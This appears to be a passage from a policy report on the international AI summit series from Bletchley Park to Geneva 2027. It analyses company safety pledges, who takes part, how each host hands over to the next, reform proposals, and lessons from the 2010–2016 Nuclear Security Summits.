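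**Hosts can publish who attends and what companies ask for.** They can list the participants in each session, including closed ones, and the meetings their ministers hold with companies beforehand. After the summit, they can also publish companies' written comments on draft texts, which would remove much of the guesswork about companies' influence. Governments will sometimes have good reasons for secrecy. In January 2026 a British minister declined to say which developers had given the institute early access to their models, citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament. Those reasons are stronger before a model's release than after, so a host could ask companies to agree in advance that the information will be disclosed later.

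**Separating commercial events.** The host can hold investment announcements on another day and in another building, away from the leaders' sessions. It should also use different officials to negotiate investments and safety pledges, so that a company can't offer investment in exchange for leniency on safety. The drawback is that some leaders and executives come mainly for the deals and may skip the rest.

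**Pledges should include dates and definitions.** British lawmakers set a useful example in their August 2025 letter to Google, described in Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). They asked the company to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their work. A pledge also has to define which models it covers. OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model".

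A host could rewrite the Bletchley agreement as a pledge that outsiders can check. For example, a company could promise to give a named institute access to every model above an agreed capability level at least 30 days before public release. Within 14 days of release, it would publish the dates of the tests and any changes it made because of them. It would also state in advance which findings would make it delay a release. Fewer companies might accept such terms at first, but the host could let others join later, as happened with the Seoul commitments.

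## Choosing who else attends: developing countries, civil society, academics and unions

Governments need access to the companies' models, so companies can count on an invitation. Developing countries, campaign groups, unions and academics have less to bargain with, and their role depends much more on the host.

A host can include a group in four ways. It can admit the group to the room, let it speak, let it comment on the draft text while governments are still negotiating, or give it a say in the follow-up. That say could be a seat on the board of a new fund or a formal role in checking pledges.

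The Paris and New Delhi summit texts were almost final before the leaders arrived, so it was too late for speakers from outside government to change much.

| Group | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | A few endorsed the text | A few endorsed the ministers' text, none the leaders' | India co-chaired; four countries helped to found the public-interest platform | India wrote the text; many more endorsed it |
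| Civil society | A few people in the room, at least one of whom addressed leaders | Partners in planned work on risk thresholds | Seats in working groups, little visible effect on the text | Many sessions, but no entry on the leaders' main day |
| Unions | Complained about their exclusion | No role in the texts | Some of their concerns in the text; no union on any list of signatories | Training in the text, but not working conditions |
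| Academics | Led the new scientific report | Ministers noted the interim report | Their own conference; a few institutes on one list of signatories | Many events; no mention of the report in the text |

### Where the endorsing countries come from

| Region | Bletchley Park | Seoul (ministers) | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3 | 3 | 7 | 12 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
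| Asia and the Middle East | 11 | 10 | 10 | 23 |
| Europe | 9 | 8 | 34 | 37 |
| North America and Oceania | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| All countries | 28 | 27 | 58 | 90 |

These counts use the lists from the UK government, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the Prime Minister of Canada and India's Ministry of External Affairs. They leave out international organisations and New Zealand's late endorsement of the Bletchley Declaration. Armenia, Cyprus and Russia count as European here, and Turkey as part of Asia and the Middle East.

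The 12 African countries on the New Delhi list are Botswana, Egypt, Ethiopia, the Gambia, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Rwanda, Senegal, Seychelles and Tanzania. The Bletchley Park list had only three, but the whole list more than tripled between the two summits, so Africa's share rose only from 11% to 13%. African countries make up 28% of the UN's members. The share from Latin America and the Caribbean rose from 7% to 14%, close to the region's 17% of UN members.

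Paris had 30 more endorsing countries than Bletchley Park, but Europe accounted for 25 of them, so participation grew little outside Europe. Most of the growth in New Delhi came from Asia and Latin America.

Some countries have also dropped out. Kenya and Rwanda are the only African countries to have endorsed all four texts, and Chile is the only one in Latin America. Nigeria endorsed the first three but not the New Delhi Declaration. Turkey endorsed the texts from Bletchley Park and Seoul but neither of the later ones. South Africa, Djibouti, Uruguay and the African Union Commission were on the Paris list but not the New Delhi one. It is unclear why. Nigeria and South Africa have two of Africa's largest economies, so their absence matters more than a count of countries shows.

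The Seoul leaders' declaration had the narrowest group of endorsers of all the summit texts, with none from Africa or Latin America. In it, the leaders of ten countries and the EU promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders" in discussions of AI governance. Ministers from five African and Latin American countries joined the talks the next day.

### What developing countries wanted and what they got

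Developing countries' main priorities are affordable computing power, useful data, AI that works in their languages, training, and a say in writing the rules. The summits have addressed all five priorities, but only some of these priorities have received funding.

The summits have made relatively good progress on training. At Bletchley Park, governments welcomed policies that could help developing countries build their AI capacity, and Britain separately announced its £80 million programme for Africa. In Seoul, ministers committed to promoting AI education and recognised a need to develop talent together with developing countries. The New Delhi working group added principles and a playbook but did not provide a budget.

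**Data** received funding in Paris through the $400 million that donors pledged to the Current AI foundation. A footnote in the French presidency's version of the Paris statement names the public-interest platform's nine founders, including four lower- or middle-income countries: India, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Being founders could give these countries a say in the follow-up that endorsement alone does not.

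The summits have mostly discussed **computing power** without providing it. In New Delhi, governments recognised that affordable access to AI resources is critical if all countries are to develop and use AI. But their charter comes with no fund, and the money announced around the summit was mostly commercial investment or loans. A poor country can benefit from such deals, but as a customer with little influence over the terms.

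The ministers in Seoul wanted safety tests to take account of cultural and linguistic diversity, and the Paris statement also mentions linguistic diversity. The New Delhi Declaration does not mention languages. The companies' pledge to test in more languages partly fills this gap, but the companies decide which ones.

The New Delhi text went backwards on one priority of developing countries, a share in rule-making. The G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, speaking also for China, welcomed the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a place for open and inclusive discussion. Governments had backed the dialogue in Paris. New Delhi was the first of the summits held in a developing country, but its text omits the dialogue, which many developing countries support. The omission probably made the text easier for the United States to endorse.

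India's choice also shows that developing countries do not hold one position, since India belongs to the G77. India joined an American-led supply-chain alliance during its own summit, while South Africa signed the agreement founding China's new AI organisation and did not endorse India's declaration. Kenya endorsed all four summit texts and signed the Chinese agreement, and it is the only African country that Velasco and colleagues list in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

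Their needs differ too. A country that hopes to train its own models needs advanced chips, while one that will buy AI services may care more about their price and whether they work in local languages. A host that consults only India, or only the African Union, will miss many of these differences.

### Civil society and unions at Bletchley Park

On 30 October 2023, two days before the first summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Rishi Sunak an open letter. The campaign group Connected by Data, the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group and Britain's trade union federation, the TUC, organised it. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists some of the signatories, including the largest American union federation, the AFL-CIO, European and international union confederations, Amnesty International, Liberty, Privacy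 International, Consumers International and Mozilla.

The signatories complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. They objected that the event was closed and focused on remote risks from systems built by the same companies that wanted to shape the rules. They were concerned about people losing a job because of an algorithm, unfair profiling for loans, biometric surveillance and discredited methods of predictive policing. They wanted the people most exposed to such harms to have a "powerful say and equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed.

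The signatories were demanding all four levels at once. Their letter came far too late to achieve this, because Britain had already fixed the summit's aims and had been negotiating the text for weeks. They also didn't say which sessions they wanted to join or what they would add to the declaration, so ministers could easily answer that they had already consulted widely. It would have been more useful to ask to see the draft in September.

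The unions had a particularly good claim to attend. The TUC's 48 member unions represent 5.5 million workers, whereas many campaign groups have expertise but few members. Kate Bell, the TUC's assistant general secretary, said unions and wider civil society had been "denied proper representation".

A few critics did attend. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023), who runs the AI Now Institute, told government leaders and company executives that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". She argued that a handful of companies were gaining too much power through their control of data, chips and cloud computing. She also said the companies' consensus on testing would remain fragile until lawmakers put it into national law. She was able to criticise the companies in front of their executives, but nothing suggests that her speech changed any text.

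Others met outside the summit at the AI Fringe, a programme of events that included a People's Panel of 11 members of the public, who followed the discussions and made recommendations. Deccan Herald's *Empty rhetoric of AI summits is failing the public* acknowledges that Bletchley Park was exclusive, but argues that it came closest to bringing advocates of AI face to face with their critics. Later summits admitted far more people, but that does not mean they gave critics better access to those in power.

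### Wider participation in Paris and New Delhi

France involved outsiders earlier, through a steering committee and working groups that included civil society and began work months before the summit. The civil society organisations that helped prepare the map of AI governance had a real chance to shape a text, until governments cut the map from their statement. Hickok and colleagues judge that the working groups had "variable impact" and add that access to the main summit was restricted.

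The French presidency's 73-entry list of signatories even includes organisations such as the European consumer organisation BEUC, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and non-profits. None of these three is on the official list of countries and organisations. It is unclear what their signatures meant, as the statement gives them no duties or role in the follow-up.

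No union is on either list, although the Paris statement reflects some union concerns. In it, governments supported a network of observatories on AI and jobs, and wanted AI to improve working conditions and "social dialogue" (talks between employers, workers and governments). The New Delhi passage on work covers only skills and training, which don't help a worker whom an algorithm has unfairly dismissed.

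India opened its summit much more widely. IndiaAI invited civil society, universities and many others to propose events to be held before the summit, and told organisers they could play "an active role" in shaping the outcomes. Hickok and colleagues helped run one such event, which drew more than 400 people. The main venue was also open to the general public for the first time in the series.

But on 19 February, when Narendra Modi spoke and the other leaders and chief executives attended, the organisers did not let civil society in. Security may explain much of this, since the organisers restricted entry for many people that day. Security doesn't explain why, as Gupta complained, labour leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no equivalent of the chief executives' round table.

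The way executives used their platform supports the complaint. According to Digital Watch, Meta used the leaders' plenary to describe its plans for small businesses on WhatsApp, and Qualcomm celebrated a new chip designed in India. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) argue that weak claims go unchallenged when critics are absent. Their example is Sam Altman, who at the summit played down AI's energy use by saying that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". They also report that the summit's only all-women panel, where speakers discussed the exclusion of civil society, was held in a distant room as the last session of the last day.

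Hickok and colleagues call this pattern a "participation paradox", in which organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak but still keep it out of decisions about the agenda and the text. Hickok and colleagues represent such groups and so have an interest in this claim, but the dates on the drafts support it.

Hosts also have a reason to keep critics away, because they are often the target of the criticism. On the opening day at Bletchley Park, ARTICLE 19's *AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* called on Britain to roll back mass surveillance. At the end of the Indian summit, Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices of governments* (2026) accused India of using AI for authoritarian ends and said the event had glossed over human rights concerns. A host could reduce the temptation to pick only friendly groups by letting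 civil society networks and union confederations choose their own representatives.

Some groups wonder whether to attend. AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* asks whether the summits distract from work at national and local level, where pressure on the industry is most effective, such as campaigns against data centres. The question is serious for groups with small budgets. Staying at home may be sensible if the host offers only a panel, but the trip is much easier to justify if the host offers an early draft and promises to answer comments.

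### Academics as advisers and as representatives

Academics have had more influence than campaigners, but mostly as advisers. Advisers attend because of what they know and should be judged on the evidence, while representatives attend on behalf of people who should be able to choose or replace them. Yoshua Bengio can tell ministers how well current safeguards work, but his expertise does not entitle him to accept a level of risk on behalf of Kenyans or factory workers.

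The International AI Safety Report is the clearest example of expert advice. Governments nominated its advisory panel, which let countries without large AI industries take part in the scientific work. In Seoul, leaders said they intended to use such assessments to guide and align their policies where appropriate, and ministers resolved to work together on future reports. These commitments gave researchers a continuing role that no union or campaign group had, though researchers did not control how governments used their work.

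A host creates problems when it uses a professor to fill a seat meant for the public. A computer scientist from Nairobi may know a great deal about African languages but have no mandate from the people who speak them, while a union official who can speak for call-centre workers may not be able to judge a biological weapons test. The ministers in Seoul listed civil society and academia separately when they planned their work on severe-risk thresholds, and a host should do the same on its guest list.

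Scientists and the people exposed to a danger can both help set a threshold. Scientists can estimate how much a model increases the danger, but how much is acceptable is a political choice, and the people exposed to it have a claim to be heard.

### A small group that can agree or a wide group with more legitimacy

Velasco and colleagues describe legitimacy as a broadly recognised sense that a summit is fair, representative and entitled to make decisions. They think opening a summit to every country would make it more legitimate but less focused, and would make agreement harder. A smaller group of countries with advanced AI could agree on more, but others might see it as an exclusive club.

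The four summits seem to fit this account, since the two texts with the most endorsers hardly mention severe risks. But that may also be because France and India chose broader agendas, and because India was trying to satisfy a new American administration. No host has asked 90 governments to endorse a paragraph on biological weapons or loss of control, so nobody knows how many would refuse.

At Seoul, several developing countries endorsed the ministers' warnings about severe risks, which is the best evidence that developing countries are not the obstacle. They also have good reason to care about these risks. A pathogen or a cyberattack can spread to countries that have no AI companies, and a poor country is likely to have fewer hospitals and security experts to deal with it.

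Velasco and colleagues would address this with their two-track summit, which has a core group for advanced AI and a much wider one for public benefits. Each group could then work on the subject it is best equipped for, and wide participation would no longer slow the talks on severe risks.

The proposal's weak point is the membership of its core group. The possible members listed are the EU and 15 countries, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates, but none from Africa or Latin America. The suggested criteria are AI capabilities, authority over leading developers, expert talent and regulation. Geographical diversity is a further consideration, but it has little effect on the list. Kenya is missing even though it belongs to the network of safety institutes. The core group would also choose future hosts, which would extend its advantage.

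Velasco and colleagues reply that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. But they also argue that the summits are the only forum for the most capable systems. If so, a country outside the core group would have nowhere comparable to discuss those systems.

A host could fix much of this while keeping the two tracks. It could reserve seats in the core group for regional representatives, such as the African Union and a Latin American country chosen by its neighbours. It could also send the core group's draft to every participating government, with enough time to comment. The full summit could then endorse a short statement on severe risks, while the core group worked out tests and thresholds. This would take longer than the eight weeks Britain had, but Switzerland has had more than a year.

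### Making participation possible in Geneva

In April 2026, GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) summarised 52 substantive written submissions and an invitation-only round table that two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate. Contributors wanted inclusion to be a process and not just a feature of the event. They suggested meetings in several regions beforehand, structured online participation and ways for citizens to contribute. They also wanted the organisers to disclose how they choose participants and what they do with the contributions. The exercise was not a representative survey, but it took place 14 months before the Swiss summit, when outsiders could still influence the agenda.

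Alanoca and Okolo warn that visas and the cost of staying in Geneva could keep people away. Most governments already have diplomats there because of the UN, so the problem is worse for small organisations and researchers from developing countries. The date can also affect attendance. The New Delhi summit coincided with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan, which a meeting in June avoids.

Switzerland could pay for travel and issue visas early, but Hickok and colleagues point out that this is not enough. They want a standard procedure for collecting contributions and using them in decisions, and recommend learning from the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy. For Geneva, this could mean publishing a draft declaration three months ahead, accepting written comments for four weeks, and explaining which changes the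 negotiators made or rejected. Some governments will resist negotiating in public, but the hosts could still publish a summary of the comments and their own replies without revealing what each government said.

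## Passing the work from host to host without a treaty or secretariat

The summits have no common rules, so the Swiss hosts can decide for themselves how to consult outsiders. The summits also have no shared budget or list of members, so each host pays for its own event and starts again with its own staff. Governments normally found an organisation by treaty, and its secretariat then convenes the meetings, as the UN's climate secretariat does for the annual climate conferences. Velasco and colleagues point out that the AI series reversed this order by starting with the meetings. Governments have not created an organisation since.

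### How one host has followed another

The summits have no published procedure for choosing a host. In practice, a government volunteers, works out the details with the current host and announces the result at a summit. South Korea and France volunteered at Bletchley Park, and India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting its own.

The Swiss candidacy is the easiest to trace. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department covers communications, expressed Switzerland's interest at the Paris summit in February 2025 (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). That June the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, told two departments to start preparing with India. By 28 January 2026 it had secured the funding, but it left the final decision to the New Delhi meeting (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Swissinfo (2026)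 reported that on 19 February President Guy Parmelin told the leaders there that Switzerland was "ready to host the next summit" and that he looked forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. The announcements mention no vote and no rival candidate, so the hosts had probably settled the matter between themselves.

Most hosts have worked with their successor or predecessor. The handover from Seoul to Paris had no joint host, and the Paris text dropped the ministers' plan for severe-risk thresholds. That one case is weak evidence that joint hosting preserves commitments, because India co-chaired Paris and its own declaration still left out the UN dialogue that governments had supported there.

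### The gains and costs of starting afresh

The loose arrangement is fast. Britain organised the first summit in less than five months, a period in which a new treaty body would still have been negotiating its rules. The arrangement is also flexible, which let India write a text that suited a new American administration.

The largest gain from letting each host shape its summit may be leaders' attention, because a president or prime minister then has a personal stake in the summit's success. Velasco and colleagues think the resulting visibility helps sherpas get real commitments from other governments. They worry that standard procedures would weaken this effect, because hosts could no longer fit the event to their own priorities.

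The main drawback is lost knowledge. Henry de Zoete led Britain's work on the Bletchley Park summit and was one of the country's two lead negotiators for Seoul. He stopped advising the prime minister in July 2024, when the government changed, and later helped write the Oxford-led proposals. Velasco and colleagues also note that the early hosts knew a lot about the safety of advanced AI and later hosts may not.

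No one is responsible for following up on old pledges, either. A company that made the Seoul commitments has no summit office to report to, and the next host has no duty to ask about them. Each host also sets its own agenda, which is why the summits' focus has moved from safety to action to impact.

Some results have lasted because a permanent organisation looks after them. Britain's institute houses the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report, and Current AI is a foundation with its own donors. The threshold plan and the Paris map of AI governance had no such organisation. A host can therefore protect a result without a summit secretariat by naming an organisation to maintain it, as governments did when the nuclear security summits ended in 2016. Later hosts can still ignore the result, as France and India ignored the safety report in their summit texts.

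### Five design choices

Velasco and colleagues, a group led from Oxford that includes researchers in Beijing and Shanghai, published their proposals just before the Paris summit. They compare options for five parts of the series.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation | Practice so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; competing bids; turns by region; joint hosts | Turns by region, with bids inside each region, settled two years ahead | Governments volunteer |
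| Secretariat | Host's own staff; a small team that stays on; an independent body | A small team that stays on | Host's own staff |
| Participants | Host's choice; fixed members; fixed members plus guests; every country | A core group on advanced AI and a wider group on public benefits | Host's choice |
| Agenda | Host alone; parallel working groups; three successive hosts together; an international committee | Three hosts together, guided by a committee of the core group | Host alone, with working groups in Paris and New Delhi |
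| Frequency | Yearly, with online work in between; about every six months; yearly, with an interim meeting | Yearly, with an interim meeting | Longer gaps each time |

A fixed rotation of hosts, as in the G7, is predictable but can give the summit to a country that isn't ready to host it. Bidding shows which governments are committed, but it favours rich ones. Joint hosts share the cost but may deadlock. Velasco and colleagues would combine bidding with rotation among regions, and they prefer neutral venues because rival powers are more likely to attend summits there.

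The proposed rule on who may bid works against both aims. Only members of the core group could host, and Switzerland is not on the provisional list of members, so Geneva, one of the most neutral venues available, would have been ineligible. No African or Latin American country is on the list either, so neither region would ever host. Allowing any country in the region to bid would solve both problems.

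The argument over a secretariat is about trust as much as money. An independent body would be best at keeping records and tracking promises, but governments would have to agree on where to put it. The OECD already does similar work for other initiatives, but China is not a member. A small team that stays on for several summits would avoid part of this problem, though someone would still have to pay its salaries and decide whose instructions it follows. Velasco and colleagues concede that political will matters more than the design. Political will is now harder to find because the White House rejects global governance of AI and might see even a small office as the start of an agency.

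The proposed split between a core group and a wider one has the fairness problems described earlier. Velasco and colleagues make a simpler suggestion that would cost nothing: a summit host could state in its invitations that it expects heads of government, as the G20, a group of large economies, does. Some countries send a president and others a junior official, which can cause tension and suggests uneven commitment.

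The proposed method for setting the agenda is modelled on the Council of the European Union, where three successive presidencies share an 18-month programme. The previous, current and next summit hosts would plan together as a troika. However, this arrangement would soon lose the experience of earlier hosts. Today the troika would consist of India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, without Britain or South Korea, whose summits produced the main safety pledges.

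A committee of the core group would bring Britain and South Korea back, but the United States and China would have to agree on an agenda. It is unclear whether the committee or the host would win a dispute, because the committee would decide the agenda on advanced AI while the host kept "final authority" over what its summit delivers.

The recommendation on frequency has held up best. Velasco and colleagues worried that meetings every six months or so would exhaust small ministries and leave no time to carry out promises. The gaps between summits have since grown. Seoul came between six and seven months after the previous summit, Paris almost nine, New Delhi a year, and Geneva is to follow after 16 months. AI developers can release several generations of models in that time. An interim meeting of technical officials and ministers could review old pledges and new scientific findings without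 another large event. Some countries would resent the inner circle this created, but a host could ease that by publishing the papers and letting any government send comments.

Velasco and colleagues wanted governments to name the next three hosts and start building the secretariat within six months. Nearly two years later, there is no secretariat, but governments have named hosts for 2027 and 2028, and the Emirates have had roughly the two years' notice that the proposals recommend.

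### Geneva as a test of the handover

The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. The government set the summit's direction on 12 August 2026. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI.

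Fabiola Gianotti is in charge of overall coordination as the government's delegate, while Rösti's department leads the preparations. She knows many leading scientists and ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. CERN has a treaty, member states and a common budget, all of which the summits lack.

Switzerland has inherited little from New Delhi that it must use. It has contacts from the joint preparations and a place in a numbered series. On 20 February 2026 the ambassador Thomas Schneider promised to build on the results of all four earlier summits and avoid duplicating existing forums. He also said that Switzerland had "not yet decided about the focus" (Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*). Six months later, the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) mentioned no pledges from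 those summits. India's seven working groups, its shared collections of AI tools and the companies' promises to publish usage data do not automatically carry over to Geneva.

The summits' subjects carry over from host to host more than their pledges do. "Progress for all" is close to India's theme, and India's declaration avoided the word "safe". But safe use is a narrower subject than the dangers of frontier models, some of which could arise before anyone outside the developer uses the model.

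Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reports that Rösti listed the previous hosts as Britain, France and India in a speech that September. Either he or the reporter left out South Korea, a small sign of how earlier summits get forgotten.

Starting afresh also took time. Almost six of the 16 months between the two summits had passed before the Swiss government announced a theme and a delegate. It used some of that time to consult, including at the round table in April. Participants there were asked to name the likely opponents of each goal as well as the partners, according to ICT4Peace (2026).

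The findings published by GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace show that contributors were clearly frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation. They suggested a few reusable products, such as templates for auditing AI systems, and some wanted a standing platform in Geneva. The main recommendation for continuity was to set up, before the summit, a way of tracking its results. This is good advice, because ministers' support and funding are easier to get before a summit than after it. The government has so far promised only that the results should have "a lasting impact beyond the summit".

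The preparatory programme, "Road to Geneva", includes consultations open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society, and organisers can apply for official approval of their own events. C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes one, a conference on 10 November about how countries can depend less on American and Chinese AI. Approval gives an event publicity, but it doesn't ensure that the negotiators will read its conclusions. The Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* says the summit will take place alongside the research conference PAIRS and AI for Good, a yearly meeting run by the UN's telecommunications agency. Officials from small countries could attend all three on one trip.

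### Who pays for Geneva

The lack of a common budget affects the summit's agenda as well as its finances. In June 2025 the Swiss government expected to host the summit at no extra cost, using existing funds, outside contributions and sponsorship. In August 2026 it estimated that the main event would cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and it ruled that sponsors would have no influence on the agenda or the political results. Outsiders can check whether that rule is followed only if the government publishes who the sponsors are and how much each paid.

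A host that pays also expects something in return. Netzwoche reports that Rösti's most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI projects. Contributors to the April consultation had warned against a showcase for national prestige alone. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament, wants the summit to lay an international foundation for dealing with extreme risks, together with independent testing, because developers still largely check their own models. He reports in *Parldigi direkt* (Andrey, 2026) that members of all parliamentary groups filed motions calling for more ambition and money, and that the government recommended accepting them after some hesitation. More Swiss money would reduce the need for sponsors, but it would not help the Emirates host the summit a year later.

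Switzerland can still give the Emirates a better start than it had. It could invite Emirati officials to the negotiations from early 2027 and give them a list of every open pledge, with a deadline and contact person for each. The Emirates have a direct interest in that list because two Emirati developers, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, made the Seoul commitments.

### The UN Dialogue and the Manchester Compact

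Besides China's new AI organisation, two other processes now deal with some of the same issues as the summits. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI.

| | AI summits | UN Global Dialogue | G20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Whoever the host invites | Every UN member | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union |
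| Who keeps it going | The next volunteer | The UN and its staff | A rotating presidency |
| Main strength | Quick agreements and company pledges | No country depends on an invitation | Leaders of the largest economies meet every year |
| Main weakness | No lasting owner | Agreement among so many is hard | Most countries are not members |

Several thousand people from more than 170 countries came to the first UN Dialogue, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). That is almost twice the number of countries that endorsed India's declaration, though attending a discussion is easier than endorsing a text. The Dialogue can give every government a place by right and continue without a country volunteering to host. It is also harder for a single host to keep a subject off the agenda. The New Delhi Declaration named no dangers, but Rösti, speaking for about 40 countries,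 named arbitrary surveillance and disinformation as threats.

The Dialogue is less suited to getting specific promises from the few companies that build frontier models. It also faces the American hostility that Kratsios expressed in New Delhi. Velasco and colleagues recommend that the summits share their findings with the UN and coordinate their dates with it. Rösti at least linked the two processes by announcing the date of the Geneva summit at the Dialogue.

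The Manchester Compact is closer to the original purpose of the series. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, said on 30 November 2026 that people must remain able to direct advanced AI. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027* (2026), the compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. These proposals are more specific than anything governments endorsed in Paris or New Delhi.

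Britain started the summit series but is taking these proposals to the G20, perhaps simply because it has the presidency. The G20 already has much of what Velasco and colleagues want for the summits, including fixed members, a troika and an expectation that leaders attend. The United States and China are both members, so Britain doesn't have to decide whether to invite them.

The G20 cannot make them agree, however. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump rejects global rules for AI. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report of 4 December, cites China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable as further obstacles. Its headline refers to a "coalition of the willing", which suggests a smaller agreement. If the United States stayed out, the compact would lose the G20's main advantage over a summit.

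Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ministers similarly delayed their response on AI regulation in 2023 because of the Bletchley Park summit. If the international agreement stalls, the domestic law could be delayed too.

The Geneva summit could help the compact because it is in June, and G20 leaders usually meet late in the year. Officials and company engineers could use the summit to define a reportable incident and an independent check, and British negotiators could then take the definitions to Manchester. Switzerland and the Emirates, the next two summit hosts, do not belong to the G20, so Britain would have to invite them if it wants them to attend.

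## Learning from the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016

Between 2010 and 2016, the leaders of about 50 countries met four times to keep terrorists from getting the material for a nuclear bomb. Like the later AI summits, the Nuclear Security Summits ran without a treaty or a secretariat and relied on voluntary promises. But many of these promises were specific enough for outsiders to check, and countries kept most of them.

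In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama announced the idea for the Nuclear Security Summits. In *Nuclear Disarmament Summits*, Davenport (2024) writes that Obama called nuclear terrorism the most immediate and extreme threat to global security. Obama wanted countries to secure all vulnerable civilian nuclear material within four years.

| Summit | Countries | Joint pledges by groups of countries |
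|---|---|---|
| Washington, April 2010 | 47 | None |
| Seoul, March 2012 | 53 | 13 |
| The Hague, March 2014 | 53 | 14 |
| Washington, March–April 2016 | 52 | 21 |

The figures come from *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance* by the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit that followed the summits from the start.

### One narrow goal

The leaders concentrated on highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, the materials that can fuel a nuclear bomb. Laura Holgate, the American sherpa, explains why in an essay in *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018). Terrorists could not make either material themselves, because that takes large and expensive plants, but a group that obtained enough of it could build a crude bomb without much difficulty. Governments therefore had to remove the material or guard it better. The leaders left disarmament and nuclear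 power to other forums, where both subjects caused bitter disputes. Velasco and colleagues similarly think that the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, succeeded partly because its scope was so clear.

Between summits, the sherpas negotiated a joint communiqué and prepared their leaders. Every participant had to accept the wording, so the communiqués contained mostly voluntary recommendations with many caveats. Leaders made firmer promises separately and reported on them at the next summit.

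Some governments resisted this reporting. *The Nuclear Security Summit* (Cann, Davenport and Parker, 2016) reports that countries rejected a common template before the Seoul summit and objected to reporting on promises that were not legally binding. But more than 90% of them submitted progress reports in 2012 and 2014. The reports varied in detail, which made them hard to compare, though Davenport found from public sources that governments had reported honestly.

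### House gifts and gift baskets

A "house gift" was a specific action that one country promised to take. The Obama administration asked leaders to bring one to the first summit, and 30 countries announced 67. By the Seoul summit, countries had completed more than 80% of these pledges and were working on another 10%, according to Davenport. Cann and colleagues put the share fulfilled at more than 90%, perhaps because they counted some pledges that were nearly finished.

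Ukraine's pledge shows how this worked. In April 2010 it promised to remove all its highly enriched uranium by 2012, and half of it by the end of 2010. The promise was easy to check because it covered all the uranium and had a date. Ukraine completed the removal in March 2012, the month of the Seoul summit. The uranium was enough for four bombs, according to the White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* (2016). In 2014 Russia seized Crimea and war broke out in eastern Ukraine, where a stock of bomb material would have been another danger.

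A "gift basket" was a joint pledge that willing countries could make without the consent of the others. At the Hague summit, the United States, South Korea and the Netherlands led one on the non-binding security guidance of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). They and 32 other countries promised to meet the intent of this guidance, assess their own security, invite outside reviewers and make sure their security staff were competent.

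In October 2014 the IAEA circulated the pledge so that any of its members could join. Jordan joined in 2015, and China and India, which had never joined a gift basket before, joined at the 2016 summit. At that summit, 12 countries announced plans to host new IAEA review missions. Davenport adds that these reviews once carried a stigma because people thought they were for countries with poor security, but that governments came to see them as good practice.

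The most successful gift baskets had deadlines and required countries to report. The organisers of one on information security listed 13 voluntary actions and published which countries had completed each. An AI summit could easily copy this.

### What the summits added to existing work

Kutchesfahani and colleagues count more than 935 national commitments over the four summits. The White House counted about 350, so they must have defined commitments differently. Davenport reports that by early 2018 countries had completed or made progress on nearly all of the 935. That is a good record, but "made progress" is a lenient standard, and governments tended to promise what they knew they could achieve.

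The number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 32 in 2010 to 24 at the end of 2015, according to Cann and colleagues. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, counted 22 countries with at least one kilogram of this material (NTI, 2023). Kutchesfahani and colleagues report a fall from more than 50 countries to 22, but most of that decline happened before the first summit.

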